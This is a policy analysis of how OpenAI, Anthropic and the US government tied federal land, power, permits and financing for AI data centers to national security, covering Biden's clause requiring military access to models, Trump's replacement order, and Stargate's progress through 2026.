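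Before discussing the site, Park described OpenAI's work with Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The partnership had begun in January and included basic science, cybersecurity and the detection of biological threats. The Energy Department owns both the laboratory and the land under discussion, so any official who read the letter would have seen the two together. Park's stated reason for linking them was that scientists and supercomputers would be more useful near each other. Park seems to have cited the work as a qualification, and didn't offer to do more at Los Alamos in return for land or hint that OpenAI would do less without it.

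Park also left open whether OpenAI wanted federal land. The company would first check whether a federal site offered faster permits, equipment and grid connections. A company in that position has little reason to offer military work in exchange for land, although it may also be understating its interest to get better terms. Nextgov's *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025) reports that by June, OpenAI had taken similar requests for energy, supply chains and workers to a House working group.

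*Build AI in America*, which Anthropic published on July 21, relied much more on the government's legal powers. Anthropic wanted the government to lease Defense and Energy Department land in the West, close to other federal land where developers could build solar or geothermal plants. Agencies could shorten the environmental review that federal land requires by studying the general effects of data centers right away, before anyone had chosen a site. The Energy Department could also become a partner in private power line projects and approve the routes itself, without waiting for state regulators.

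Anthropic thought the president might, as a last resort, use the Defense Production Act to make a utility connect a data center. It also saw a possible route in Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the emergency power that has kept old coal plants open. To use it, the energy secretary would have to declare the growth in demand an emergency and renew the order every 90 days.

Some of these powers exist only for national defense or emergencies. The president can't use the Defense Production Act just because a data center would be good for the economy. Anthropic therefore needed a defense argument to make its legal case, and it argued that leadership in AI would preserve the military advantages of democratic countries. So when a lab cites national security in a request for electricity, it may be meeting a legal requirement as well as telling officials what they like to hear.

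Anthropic based this case on the importance of frontier AI in general and didn't mention any work it did for the military. Still, a lab whose models the armed forces already use could make the case more easily. That gives every lab a reason to want military customers, even if nobody in government proposes a deal.

In return, Anthropic suggested that if the federal government approved the power lines, it could make developers pay for them instead of adding the cost to ordinary customers' electricity bills.

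### The dispute over a backstop

OpenAI's requests for money grew in the autumn. In its September paper *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), OpenAI asked for federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips. Under such a guarantee, the government covers some or all of the loss if the borrower fails to repay, so banks charge less interest. OpenAI also asked for federal loans for new kinds of power plants connected to AI, and repeated its request for priority under the Defense Production Act.

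This time the company promised to work with utilities to cut its power use when the grid was under strain, and said it could already take training runs offline at short notice. In return, it wanted regulators to speed up connections for data centers that could do this. The trade makes sense because utilities build the grid for the few hours of highest demand, and a customer that can switch off during those hours needs less new equipment. In June 2026, FERC pushed regional grid operators toward a similar arrangement for every large customer.

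On October 27, Lehane (2025) wrote to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. Lehane wanted the country to build 100 GW of new generating capacity a year, about twice what it had added in 2024. His financial requests were for several different groups:

| Who would benefit | What OpenAI asked for |
|---|---|
| Companies that build AI data centers or servers | A tax credit that so far covered semiconductor manufacturing |
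| Makers of transformers, cables and other grid parts | The same tax credit, plus grants, loans and loan guarantees |
| Builders of power lines | Federal loans and grants |
| Producers of copper, aluminum and rare earths | Government purchases for a strategic reserve |

The Chips Act tax credit was worth 35 percent of qualifying costs, according to *OpenAI asked Trump administration to expand Chips Act tax credit*. If the whole cost of OpenAI's $100 billion campus qualified, the government would give up $35 billion in taxes. Yet OpenAI's letter asking for the expansion got little press attention until the following week, when its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke at a Wall Street Journal event.

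On November 5, Friar described how OpenAI might pay for its data centers through an "ecosystem" of banks, private equity and a federal backstop or guarantee, according to Newsio's *Trump AI czar Sacks says no federal bailout for AI* (2025). A guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let the company take on more debt. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, she answered "Exactly," according to Common Dreams. *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI* reports that she also called the government "incredibly forward-leaning" and thought it had come to see AI as almost a "national strategic asset".

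Within hours, Friar took it back in a LinkedIn post, writing that OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point" (quoted in AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea*, 2025).

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies, and if one failed, others would take its place. But he added that he wanted to make permits and power generation easier, in a post quoted in *David Sacks Responds To OpenAI* (2025). Unnamed officials confirmed on November 7 that the administration had no plans for a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

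Hours after Sacks's post, Altman denied that OpenAI had or wanted government guarantees for its data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025). His denial was consistent with the October letter, in which Lehane had asked for guarantees for manufacturers and a tax credit for data centers, but it is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had written earlier. In March, Lehane had wanted government guarantees to help pay for AI infrastructure. In May, Park had asked for purchase guarantees and cheap loans for supercomputer projects. In September, OpenAI had wanted loan guarantees to help companies like itself buy chips. Friar's word, "backstop," had also appeared in bold type in the company's blueprint a year before.

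OpenAI had been asking for something like a backstop for a year, and when the public noticed, the administration refused. OpenAI was by then working for the Pentagon, and if it had hoped that this work would earn it financial support, it was disappointed. Sacks still offered faster permits, but to the whole industry.

Sacks's reasoning also shows a limit to the national security argument. If AI is a strategic asset, the government has a reason to make sure the United States has strong labs, but that doesn't mean it should save OpenAI in particular, as long as Google, Anthropic and others can do the same work.

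Despite the denials, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Sacks and Kratsios on November 18 to ask about any plans to "prop up" AI companies (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She pointed to the administration's close ties with AI executives and donors, including millions of dollars in donations for Trump's new ballroom. Donations are another way to win favor, and a lab that relied on them would have less need to offer military work. In January 2026, Warren's office (2026) published a second letter, in which she listed OpenAI's requests from March, October and November and contrasted them with the company's assurances that its finances were sound.

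### "Classified Stargate" and strategic compute

In the October letter, Lehane also wrote that the military and intelligence agencies had too few AI chips in their classified systems. He proposed a "Classified Stargate", named after OpenAI's commercial data center program, in which private investors and the government would together build secure data centers just for government AI. He noted that agencies would then no longer depend on the big cloud companies, which both supply OpenAI and compete with it.

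On May 26, 2026, Lehane (2026) returned to the subject in a letter to the four party leaders in Congress, Mike Johnson, Hakeem Jeffries, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. He asked for a supply of "strategic compute", meaning chips, data centers, energy and technical staff that the government would control and keep ready for frontier models, much as it keeps oil in the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. He argued that new models arrive every few months but new data centers take much longer, so an agency that waits for a model before ordering the computers will always be late.

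Lehane again gave the example of Los Alamos, which could run OpenAI's o3 model on national security problems because it already had a suitable supercomputer. He also cited a New York Times report, published four days earlier, that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI. He wanted Congress to go beyond a single round of funding.

In the letter, Lehane asked the government to buy much more of the kind of computing that runs OpenAI's models. He did not ask for power or permits for OpenAI's own campuses. The letter contains almost no terms. Lehane named no sum, amount of capacity or supplier, and he offered the government no discount or shares in OpenAI. He wrote only that the company stood "ready to help".

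### Abiri's argument about China

In nearly all of these documents, the companies cited competition with China as a reason for the government to act. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that companies and politicians use this competition to avoid regulation, and calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice". In Abiri's account, once people see AI as a race their country must not lose, any rule that slows a company down seems to help the rival country. The company can then ask for the freedom it wanted anyway and present it as a patriotic duty.

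Abiri argues that the case for giving up regulation depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by moving fast will last, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that the extra speed is worth more to national security than the safety given up. He disputes all three. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months.

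OpenAI's March submission fits his description well. Lehane used China to argue for relief from state laws, changes to export rules, new power lines and faster government purchases. He even used it to argue about copyright, writing that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American companies couldn't rely on fair use. OpenAI was facing copyright lawsuits at the time and would have wanted a broad fair use rule even if China had no AI industry.

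Abiri's case against Anthropic is weaker. He quotes the company as urging the government to "eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", but the sentence in Anthropic's submission continues "at the federal agencies". Anthropic was asking the government to make it easier for federal employees to use AI, and wasn't asking for freedom from regulation.

Elsewhere in the same submission, Anthropic used China to argue for more rules. It wanted tighter controls on chip exports, and it wanted the government to require labs to test their models if evidence showed that AI posed critical security risks. This isn't the Regulation Sacrifice, though a lab can have selfish reasons to support regulation too, because rules may hurt its competitors more.

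The argument about China also fits electricity better than it fits copyright or state laws. Data centers need power, and China is adding more of it than the United States. OpenAI reported that China added 429 GW of capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51 GW. But the comparison overstates the gap in AI, because the Chinese figure covers factories, homes and everything else in a country of 1.4 billion people, and much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which produce their full output only part of the time.

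Abiri writes of companies seeking "regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation", and Lehane's proposal on state laws was such an exchange. The cooperation was letting the government test models and learn about their risks. Abiri doesn't claim that a lab offered to work for the military in return for a power line.

### The trades that OpenAI put in writing

No lab offered military cooperation as the price of power, land or permits in any of these documents. OpenAI was perfectly willing to write down other trades:

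| Date | What OpenAI offered or suggested | What companies would get |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Computing power for public universities | Subsidies and other support from states |
| March 2025 | Access to companies' knowledge of AI and its risks | Relief from state AI laws |
| March 2025 | Help with using public records to make better policy | Government records in digital form |
| September 2025 | Lower electricity use when the grid is strained | Faster connection to the grid |
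| October 2025 | Cooperation with the federal office that tests AI models | Protection from liability under state laws |

Classified Stargate came closer to joining defense and infrastructure, as did Lehane's suggestion in March 2025 that the government promise to buy computing power. That promise would give agencies "the compute" they needed and show investors that there was demand. If the Pentagon signed such a contract, OpenAI could borrow more cheaply to build a data center, so the military work and the federal help would be the same transaction. But any large customer helps a supplier in this way. OpenAI would be selling the Pentagon computing power, not doing it a favor in the hope of getting something else.

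Neither of OpenAI's 2025 letters to the science office offered defense work in exchange for power or land, which is some evidence that the company made no such offer. OpenAI marked both letters as approved for public release, and a company is unlikely to propose an embarrassing deal in a letter it expects reporters to read. But Buchanan and Collins argued openly for a bargain between labs and the security agencies, and OpenAI's letters proposed many other trades. If OpenAI had thought of defense work as something to trade, it could have included that too. The evidence is a little weaker for Anthropic, which proposed fewer trades of any kind.

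It has no bearing on anticipatory cooperation, which involves no stated trade. It also provides no evidence about xAI, whose turbines gave it more to fear from federal regulators than either company had. If the government made the demand, we should look for it in the leases, loans and orders that officials wrote.

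## Did the government ever make military cooperation a condition of its help?

The government did so once, in an executive order that President Biden signed on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), offered developers federal land for AI data centers, and one of the lease terms would have committed them to let the government use their models for national security. President Trump revoked the order that July, and nobody appears to have signed a lease under it.

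### How a company would have won a site

Biden gave the Defense and Energy departments until February 28 to identify at least three sites each, if possible, on land they managed. Each site had to suit clean power plants and the "frontier AI data center" they would supply, meaning one that could train a model about as good as the best of its time. Officials were to favor land near high-voltage lines with spare capacity, and near communities that wanted a data center. The Interior Department would look for other federal land where developers could build the power plants.

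The two departments were to open the sites to competitive bids by March 31 and close bidding within 30 days. If Halden, the invented company, had bid for its airfield, it would have submitted a construction plan, its funding sources, its labor standards, a description of the models it meant to train there and a site security plan. Officials would have judged the bid on at least 16 criteria, including the skill of Halden's AI researchers and the effect on other customers' electricity bills. One criterion let them weigh any other consideration of national defense, national security or the public interest, so even before discussing a lease, they could have favored a company that worked for the military.

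The departments were to announce the winners by June 30. A winner could apply for a lease and for the federal permits it needed, which agencies aimed to issue by the end of 2025. Construction would start by January 1, 2026, and the data center would run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

Halden would have paid fair market value for the land, as well as paying for the power plants, new transmission lines, the agencies' environmental reviews and eventually clearing the site. Biden offered to have agencies process permits for these sites first and to have the Energy Department help find grid connections. Because delay is so expensive, that speed could be worth more than free land.

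The conditions applied only to federal sites. Biden also told permitting agencies to assign staff to AI projects across the country, and told the Army Corps of Engineers to find or create nationwide permits that could speed up data center construction. A lab building on private land could have used this help without promising anything in return.

### The lease terms and clause (vii)

Section 4(h) of the order listed ten terms for the leases, several of which had nothing to do with defense. Halden would have had to buy enough new clean power to match its use hour by hour, plan to offer spare computing power to startups, and buy some American-made chips or work toward using them.

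Three terms dealt with security risks. Halden would have followed federal standards for protecting the site and everything in it, including model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to get the model. It would have signed an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department office that studied frontier models, to cooperate on research and tests of the models developed or run at the site. It would also have reported who was investing in the project and limited the role of anyone the defense or energy secretary considered a security risk.

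A lab could accept all three and still never work for the military. Clause (vii) went further. It required companies that owned or operated data centers on federal sites to help harness AI for "national security, military preparedness, and intelligence operations". It also required them to commit to giving the government access to models developed on those sites, and to "critical resources derivative of such models", a phrase the order didn't define. Each part came with qualifiers:

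| What the company would do | Qualifiers in the order |
|---|---|
| Help harness AI for national security, the military and intelligence | "appropriate steps"; "with appropriate safeguards" |
| Join the government in regular assessments of what its models meant for national security | "as consistent with applicable legal authorities"; "as appropriate" |
| Commit to giving the government access to the models for national security uses | "as appropriate and consistent with any relevant Federal procurement laws and regulations" |
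| Supply the models in a way that didn't tie the government to one vendor | "To the extent feasible" |

The secretaries' duty to impose any of the ten terms also applied only as far as their legal authority allowed and the terms served national defense, national security or the public interest. Given this discretion, Halden's lawyers would surely have asked the department to soften the access commitment or leave it out.

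The price rule required the company to provide access "at terms at least no less favorable than current market rates". The order was unclear about whom the terms had to favor, but the natural reading is the government, since the rule limits what the company could ask of it. The military would then have paid the market price or less. Halden would still have had a paying customer, and would mainly have given up the freedom to turn that customer away. A lab that wanted Pentagon contracts would have lost very little.

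The clause bound only the owner or operator of the data center, but many labs rent their computing from somebody else. If Halden had built the campus and rented it to a lab, Halden would have promised access to a model it didn't own, and would have needed a matching promise from the lab in the rental contract. The access commitment didn't cover a model that a lab had trained elsewhere and only ran at the airfield. The order also didn't settle whether a lab could keep its own limits on how the military used a model.

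Biden's staff didn't draw attention to the access commitment. The White House fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, listed several lease obligations, including clean power, fair wages and domestic chips. Its closest reference to clause (vii) was a line about evaluating models, partly for their potential to advance national security objectives. Officials may have thought the commitment was minor, or expected it to be unpopular. They weren't hiding it, because the full text was public. Within a day, the law firm Gibson Dunn had described the commitment to potential bidders in *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (Gibson Dunn, 2025).

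### From the 2024 memorandum to the lease

Clause (vii) cited National Security Memorandum 25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which Biden had signed on October 24, 2024. In it, Biden set three aims: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use powerful AI for national security, and to build international rules for AI. The second aim included the phrase "with appropriate safeguards", which Biden's staff repeated in the lease clause.

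In the memorandum's section on keeping America's lead, Biden told the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits and incentives for data centers, power plants and transmission lines. In a separate section on military and intelligence use, he told the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to improve how they bought AI, partly so that companies new to government contracting could compete. Nothing in the public text made the permits depend on the contracts, but the memorandum also had a classified annex.

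Cooperation under the memorandum was voluntary. The AI Safety Institute was to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". Less than three months later, Biden planned to make testing and access for the military conditions of leases. No general law required labs to do either, but the government could set terms as their landlord. This is the clearest case of the federal government trying to use infrastructure to get cooperation from AI companies.

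Access under clause (vii) had to be consistent with a separate framework on how national security agencies could use AI. In the memorandum, Biden had ordered that this framework include a list of prohibited uses. Government policy would therefore have given some protection to a lab that signed in January 2025, even if its own contract did not. But a later president could change the policy, and the lab would still be bound by its commitment in the lease.

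Biden said he wanted the labs' help because the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it was slow to use AI for national security. In the order, he gave similar reasons for building data centers in the United States. So even in the one written exchange, rivalry with China was a reason for both the federal help and the government's interest in the labs' cooperation.

### Why nobody signed

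The order stayed in force for six months under Trump, but the Energy Department fell behind its timetable almost at once. On April 7, a week after bidding should have opened, the department was still asking companies for information about 16 possible sites. The law firm Perkins Coie found in *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands* that this request was largely consistent with Biden's order, except that the department no longer required clean power.

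Trump revoked the order on July 23. The next day the Department of Energy chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and expected to invite bids "in the coming months", according to its *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025). It had therefore not yet held the competition that was supposed to come before a lease.

The Defense Department seems to have done even less. In October 2025 the Air Force offered land at five bases. Breaking Defense's *Air Force offers federal land for private-sector AI data centers* called this the Pentagon's first concrete step under Trump's replacement order, and the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* traces the offer to two of Trump's orders. When the Army chose developers for two bases in March 2026, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll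 described one of the projects as the first data center on this scale that the Pentagon had ever done (Nieberg 2026, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*). That would be untrue if the Pentagon had signed a lease for a similar campus under Biden.

OpenAI and Anthropic both made their requests about federal land during those six months. When Chan Park mentioned OpenAI's work with Los Alamos in his May letter, clause (vii) was still official policy, so he may have wanted to show that the company could easily meet it. He may equally have expected Trump to scrap the clause, since the department had presented its request as part of Trump's agenda. Anthropic published its proposal for leases two days before the revocation. The prospect of giving the military access to their models evidently didn't stop either company from asking, though neither had yet seen a lease.

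### What Trump put in its place

In July 2025, Trump replaced Biden's order with Executive Order 14318, which also told agencies to look for exclusions from environmental review. He gave no reason for the revocation, which takes up one sentence in the Federal Register.

The new order helps "Qualifying Projects", and a data center or a supporting project, such as a power line or a chip factory, can qualify in any of four ways:

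- The main sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending.
- The project adds more than 100 MW of electricity demand.
- The project "protects national security".
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

The national security test makes almost no difference to whether an AI data center qualifies under the order. The order defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 MW of new power for AI, so practically every such project also passes the test for electricity demand. A gigawatt campus would qualify whether it was built for a shopping chatbot or for the Air Force. The national security test could matter more for a small supporting project, such as a factory that makes switches for power grids.

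Trump also allowed more generous help. Biden had expected developers to cover their own costs, though he asked agencies to check whether existing loan programs could support the federal sites. Trump told the Commerce Department to start an initiative that could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which a buyer commits in advance to purchase what a project produces. OpenAI had asked for much the same kinds of support that spring. The order didn't provide any money and left the actual support to later decisions, so David Sacks could rule out a bailout in November without contradicting it.

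The order doesn't require a company to give the military access to its models, submit them for testing or do any other national security work in return for this help. Agencies must keep their financial support "consistent with the protection of national security", but this restricts the agencies and doesn't oblige a borrower to work for them. A project needed at least 100 MW of power for AI to qualify for the Air Force's offer of land, but Breaking Defense concluded that it didn't need any direct connection to national defense.

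Officials could still ask for something when they choose which companies receive sites on Interior and Energy department land. They must consult the Commerce Department about the choice, but the order gives no criteria for it, whereas Biden's clause at least had a limit and a price. A company that wants a site has to guess what will please the officials, and it may guess that military work will.

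On military bases, the order calls for competitive leases that support the Defense Department's "energy, workforce, and mission needs". A developer could meet those needs by building a power plant that also supplies the base, but the military can ask for more in individual leases. Nieberg describes the Army's plan at the two bases as trading land for access to computing power, and the Army promises more computing power "for the warfighter" in *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*. By November 2026, the Army was asking for proposals at nine more sites and preferred that any data center there be able to handle classified work, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases*.

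This is a sort of condition, but it differs from Biden's. The companies that the Army chose in March, Carlyle and CyrusOne, invest in or run data centers and don't train frontier models. The Army wants computing power from them and may also be collecting rent. Its request for proposals let a tenant pay in cash, in kind or both, provided the total was at least the fair market rent, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. A lab that rented space in one of these buildings wouldn't have to provide its model to the Army unless its contract required it.

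### The AI Action Plan

Trump's staff published their AI Action Plan alongside the new order. It contains recommendations and doesn't bind agencies or companies, as the law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out.

On permits, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) covers much of the same ground as the order. It recommends new exclusions from environmental review, more federal land, and the use of FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates permits for large projects, for every eligible data center. It also suggests a nationwide permit that would let developers build in wetlands and streams without first notifying the Army Corps. The condition attached to these measures concerns equipment, so a company could meet it and still refuse to work for the Pentagon. The computing systems should be American, and the power and telecommunications networks behind them should contain no technology from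 foreign adversaries.

The plan has a separate section on secure data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. It predicts that the agencies will use AI on some of the government's most sensitive data, so the buildings would have to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. It recommends new technical standards for such buildings and wider use of classified computing systems. It doesn't propose requiring a lab to help with this work to get a permit for a commercial campus.

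The plan's section on the Defense Department contains the recommendation closest to Biden's clause. It calls for agreements with cloud providers and other operators of computing infrastructure that would give the military priority access to their computers in a national emergency. Under such agreements, the military could get first use of chips that a lab rents if a war broke out. But the plan doesn't link the agreements to land, power or permits. The agreements would also cover only computers, whereas Biden wanted a standing commitment on the models themselves.

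### Official intent and the labs' motives

Clause (vii) is good evidence that officials in the Biden White House thought it lawful and desirable to make a company's lease depend on its help with national security. Somebody had worked through the price, the procurement rules and the risk of depending on one vendor, which suggests the clause was deliberate. It also makes the grand bargain that Buchanan and Collins later proposed look less original, since the White House they had worked in had already written a version of it.

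It is harder to judge how much the officials cared about the access commitment. It was part of one term out of ten, it came with many qualifiers, and the White House left it out of its own summary. Biden also signed the order with less than a week left in office. That made the demand easier for him to make, because his successor would have to negotiate with any lab that objected, or explain why a site stood empty because no lab would accept the terms.

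Trump's officials dropped an existing condition, clause (vii), while offering more help. Keeping it would have been the easiest way to get an explicit exchange of land for military access, so dropping it is evidence against such an exchange under Trump. The evidence is weak because he revoked the whole order, including rules on clean power and labor that his administration disliked, and there is no sign that anyone considered the clause separately. His officials may also have thought the labs would work for the military without being told to, or preferred to make demands case by case.

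The clause does make the lack of such a condition in later documents slightly stronger evidence against an explicit exchange of help for cooperation. It confirms that when federal officials wanted to bind a tenant to national security work, they put the condition in writing and published it. Suppose this raises the chance that an explicit exchange would leave a findable record from 60 percent to 80 percent. A thorough search that found nothing would then multiply the odds of an exchange, relative to a common cause of both the help and the cooperation, by 0.2 instead of 0.4. The adjustment should probably be smaller for the Trump years, because one administration's habits are a poor guide to another's.

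We can learn almost nothing about the labs' motives from the clause, because no lab ever had to choose whether to accept it. Even a signature would have been hard to interpret. Suppose Halden already sold its model to the Air Force and then signed a lease with clause (vii). It would have promised to do what it was doing anyway, and the government would have gained no new cooperation in return for the airfield. Only the choice of a lab that didn't want military work would have been informative. If such a lab had signed to get the land, or had given up a site it badly needed rather than sign, we would know how much federal help mattered to it.

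The order could still have influenced labs that never applied for a site, because any company could read it and see that officials connected federal land with military access. A lab might then have become more willing to work with the Pentagon without telling anyone why. That influence could only have started in January 2025, or a little earlier if officials had discussed the idea with companies beforehand. A lab that was already working for the military in 2024 must have had other reasons to begin.

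## What did the White House contribute to Stargate?

The White House gave Stargate a launch ceremony and promises of help with electricity. No known federal grant or loan has paid for any of its first seven American sites, and the most important permits came from states. The federal government had far more power over a later project in Abu Dhabi, which needed American approval to get its chips.

### The announcement

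President Trump hosted Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle, and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank in the Roosevelt Room on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office. Biden had issued his order on federal sites a week earlier. According to the transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), Trump announced a new company that would invest at least $500 billion in American AI infrastructure and create over 100,000 jobs "almost immediately".

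Son promised to start with $100 billion and reach $500 billion within four years. In December he had offered Trump $100 billion of investment, and Trump had told him to aim for $200 billion.

Stargate was to be privately funded. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists four initial investors: SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and Son was chairman.

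Trump promised to help the companies build faster. He said he would help "a lot through emergency declarations", and he had declared a national energy emergency the day before. He also said he would make it easy for the companies to build power plants next to their data centers. But he named no permit, site or loan, and didn't explain what an emergency declaration would let a data center developer do. When a reporter asked whether he would rescind Biden's order, he said no, because he liked the idea of opening federal land to data centers. He revoked the order six months later, though his replacement kept the offer of land.

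Hardly anyone at the announcement talked about defense. Trump called China a competitor and wanted the technology to stay in the United States, while the executives talked mostly about medicine. The only security claim was in OpenAI's written statement, which said Stargate would "provide a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". OpenAI didn't explain what the capability was or which agency would use it.

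### What was already under way

All three executives gave Trump credit. Ellison, who spoke first, told him the project would be impossible without him, then mentioned that ten buildings were already under construction in Abilene, Texas. Son then said the partners wouldn't have decided to go ahead if Trump had lost the election.

The plan also dated from the Biden years. The technology news site The Information first reported on it in March 2024, according to Boak and Miller (2025) in *Trump holds first news conference, announcing major AI investment*. They also quoted a letter to Biden's Commerce Department that autumn, in which OpenAI complained that planning and permits for such projects "can be lengthy and complex, particularly for energy infrastructure".

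At Abilene, at least, Texas rather than the federal government approved the on-site power plant. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, the developer, Crusoe, applied to build the 360 MW gas plant five months before the ceremony and got permission six days later. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood dates the application to January 2025 instead. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts the start of construction in the second quarter of 2024, and Cleanview found that Crusoe ordered its first ten turbines that December, before Trump promised that the companies could build their own power plants.

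The joint venture and SoftBank's commitment to it were both new. Son told Trump that the partners had signed on inauguration day. His claim that they did so because of the election is hard to check. An investor might well have expected faster permits under Trump, but Son had pledged $50 billion before Trump's first term and knew how much the president enjoyed such announcements. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) gives a simpler explanation for the date, that OpenAI wanted to use the publicity around the new administration.

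### What Washington did for the American sites

OpenAI and its partners announced five more sites at Abilene in September 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) reported. By April 2026 Epoch AI counted seven, with over 9 GW of planned capacity:

| Site | Planned GW | Builder | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Crusoe | On-site gas and the grid |
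| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Vantage | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SB Energy (SoftBank) | Mostly its own supply |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | STACK | On-site gas |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Vantage | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Related Digital | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | SoftBank and Foxconn | Probably the grid |

The power column shows why Washington has had so little to do. A developer that burns gas on its own land in Texas mainly needs an air permit from the state, so the governor's views probably matter more than the president's for the Texas sites. In November 2026, Texas let a contractor install 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 MW at the Shackelford County campus, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. The earlier permit had covered 709 MW, less than half of what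 the campus needs. Texas had only just ended a two-month pause in such approvals. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to pause all data center permits when she takes office in January, but she concedes that she can't stop projects that already have their permits.

Stargate has faced more obstacles in New Mexico. The state's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to the Doña Ana County site in March 2026. Environmental groups have also asked FERC to slow its permitting and allow more time for public comment, which Cleanview thinks could delay the campus by years. Federal help would be useful here, but the case reached FERC, an independent commission, long after the ceremony.

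The White House refused to provide a financial backstop in November 2025, and no federal funding for the seven sites has come to light. None of the seven is known to be on federal land, although OpenAI has since leased a 10 GW campus on a federal site in Ohio, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. There is no known emergency order for a Stargate site.

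The remaining federal help was for the whole industry. Trump's July 2025 order and FERC's instructions to grid operators may eventually save time for the sites in Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio, and for every competitor nearby. OpenAI evidently still wanted more. Shapero reports in *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework* that in November 2026 the company asked Congress to speed up transmission upgrades and restore tax incentives for clean electricity. By then voters had restricted data center construction in dozens of ballot measures, opposition that a president's support could do little to overcome, and OpenAI was promising to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its projects need.

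### From building to renting

OpenAI had meant to build and own some of these campuses, and after the ceremony its employees toured the country looking for sites of 800 MW to 1.2 GW. Although the president had called Stargate the largest AI infrastructure project in history, lenders wanted a large premium to finance OpenAI on its own and offered better terms when Oracle signed the lease. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which relays reporting by The Information, describes how OpenAI turned to partners as a result.

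Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank, DigitalBridge, and Stargate* reports that Oracle and OpenAI agreed in July 2025 to develop another 4.5 GW of capacity. In Milam County, OpenAI hoped to build its first data center, while SoftBank wanted to own the site. After long negotiations in Japan, each invested $500 million in SB Energy, SoftBank's energy company, in January 2026. SB Energy builds and operates the campus, and OpenAI controls the design.

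The joint venture Trump had announced was struggling by then. The Financial News' *U.S. AI Data Center Project 'Stargate' Still Not Up and Running* (2026), again citing The Information, attributes the delay to disagreements among the private partners. No one seems to have blamed a federal agency. In early 2026 OpenAI also declined to expand at Abilene, according to The Information (2026), and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site.

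In April OpenAI paused Stargate UK, citing regulation and energy prices. A week later, ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reported that Microsoft would rent capacity in Norway once intended for OpenAI. Exame's *Projeto Stargate, de Trump e big techs, perde força* (2026) quotes a source who told the Financial Times they no longer knew what "Stargate" meant, and describes the name as an umbrella brand for OpenAI's separate deals with suppliers. Clubic's *Stargate perd ses dirigeants et gèle le Royaume-Uni* reported that OpenAI owned no data centers.

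Stargate is not a failure. OpenAI said in April that it had secured more than 8 GW and was ahead of schedule, and it has kept renting computing capacity. In November 2026 it rented 457 MW from the cloud company TensorWave for six years, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*.

But much less capacity was running than the January 2025 figures suggested. In late April Epoch AI halved its estimate of Abilene's operating capacity, from 0.6 GW to 0.3 GW. Crusoe had finished the first two buildings in a record 12 months, then missed its March 2026 target for the next two. That same month, Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, which had no part in the White House ceremony, passed 1 GW on grid power, ahead of Abilene.

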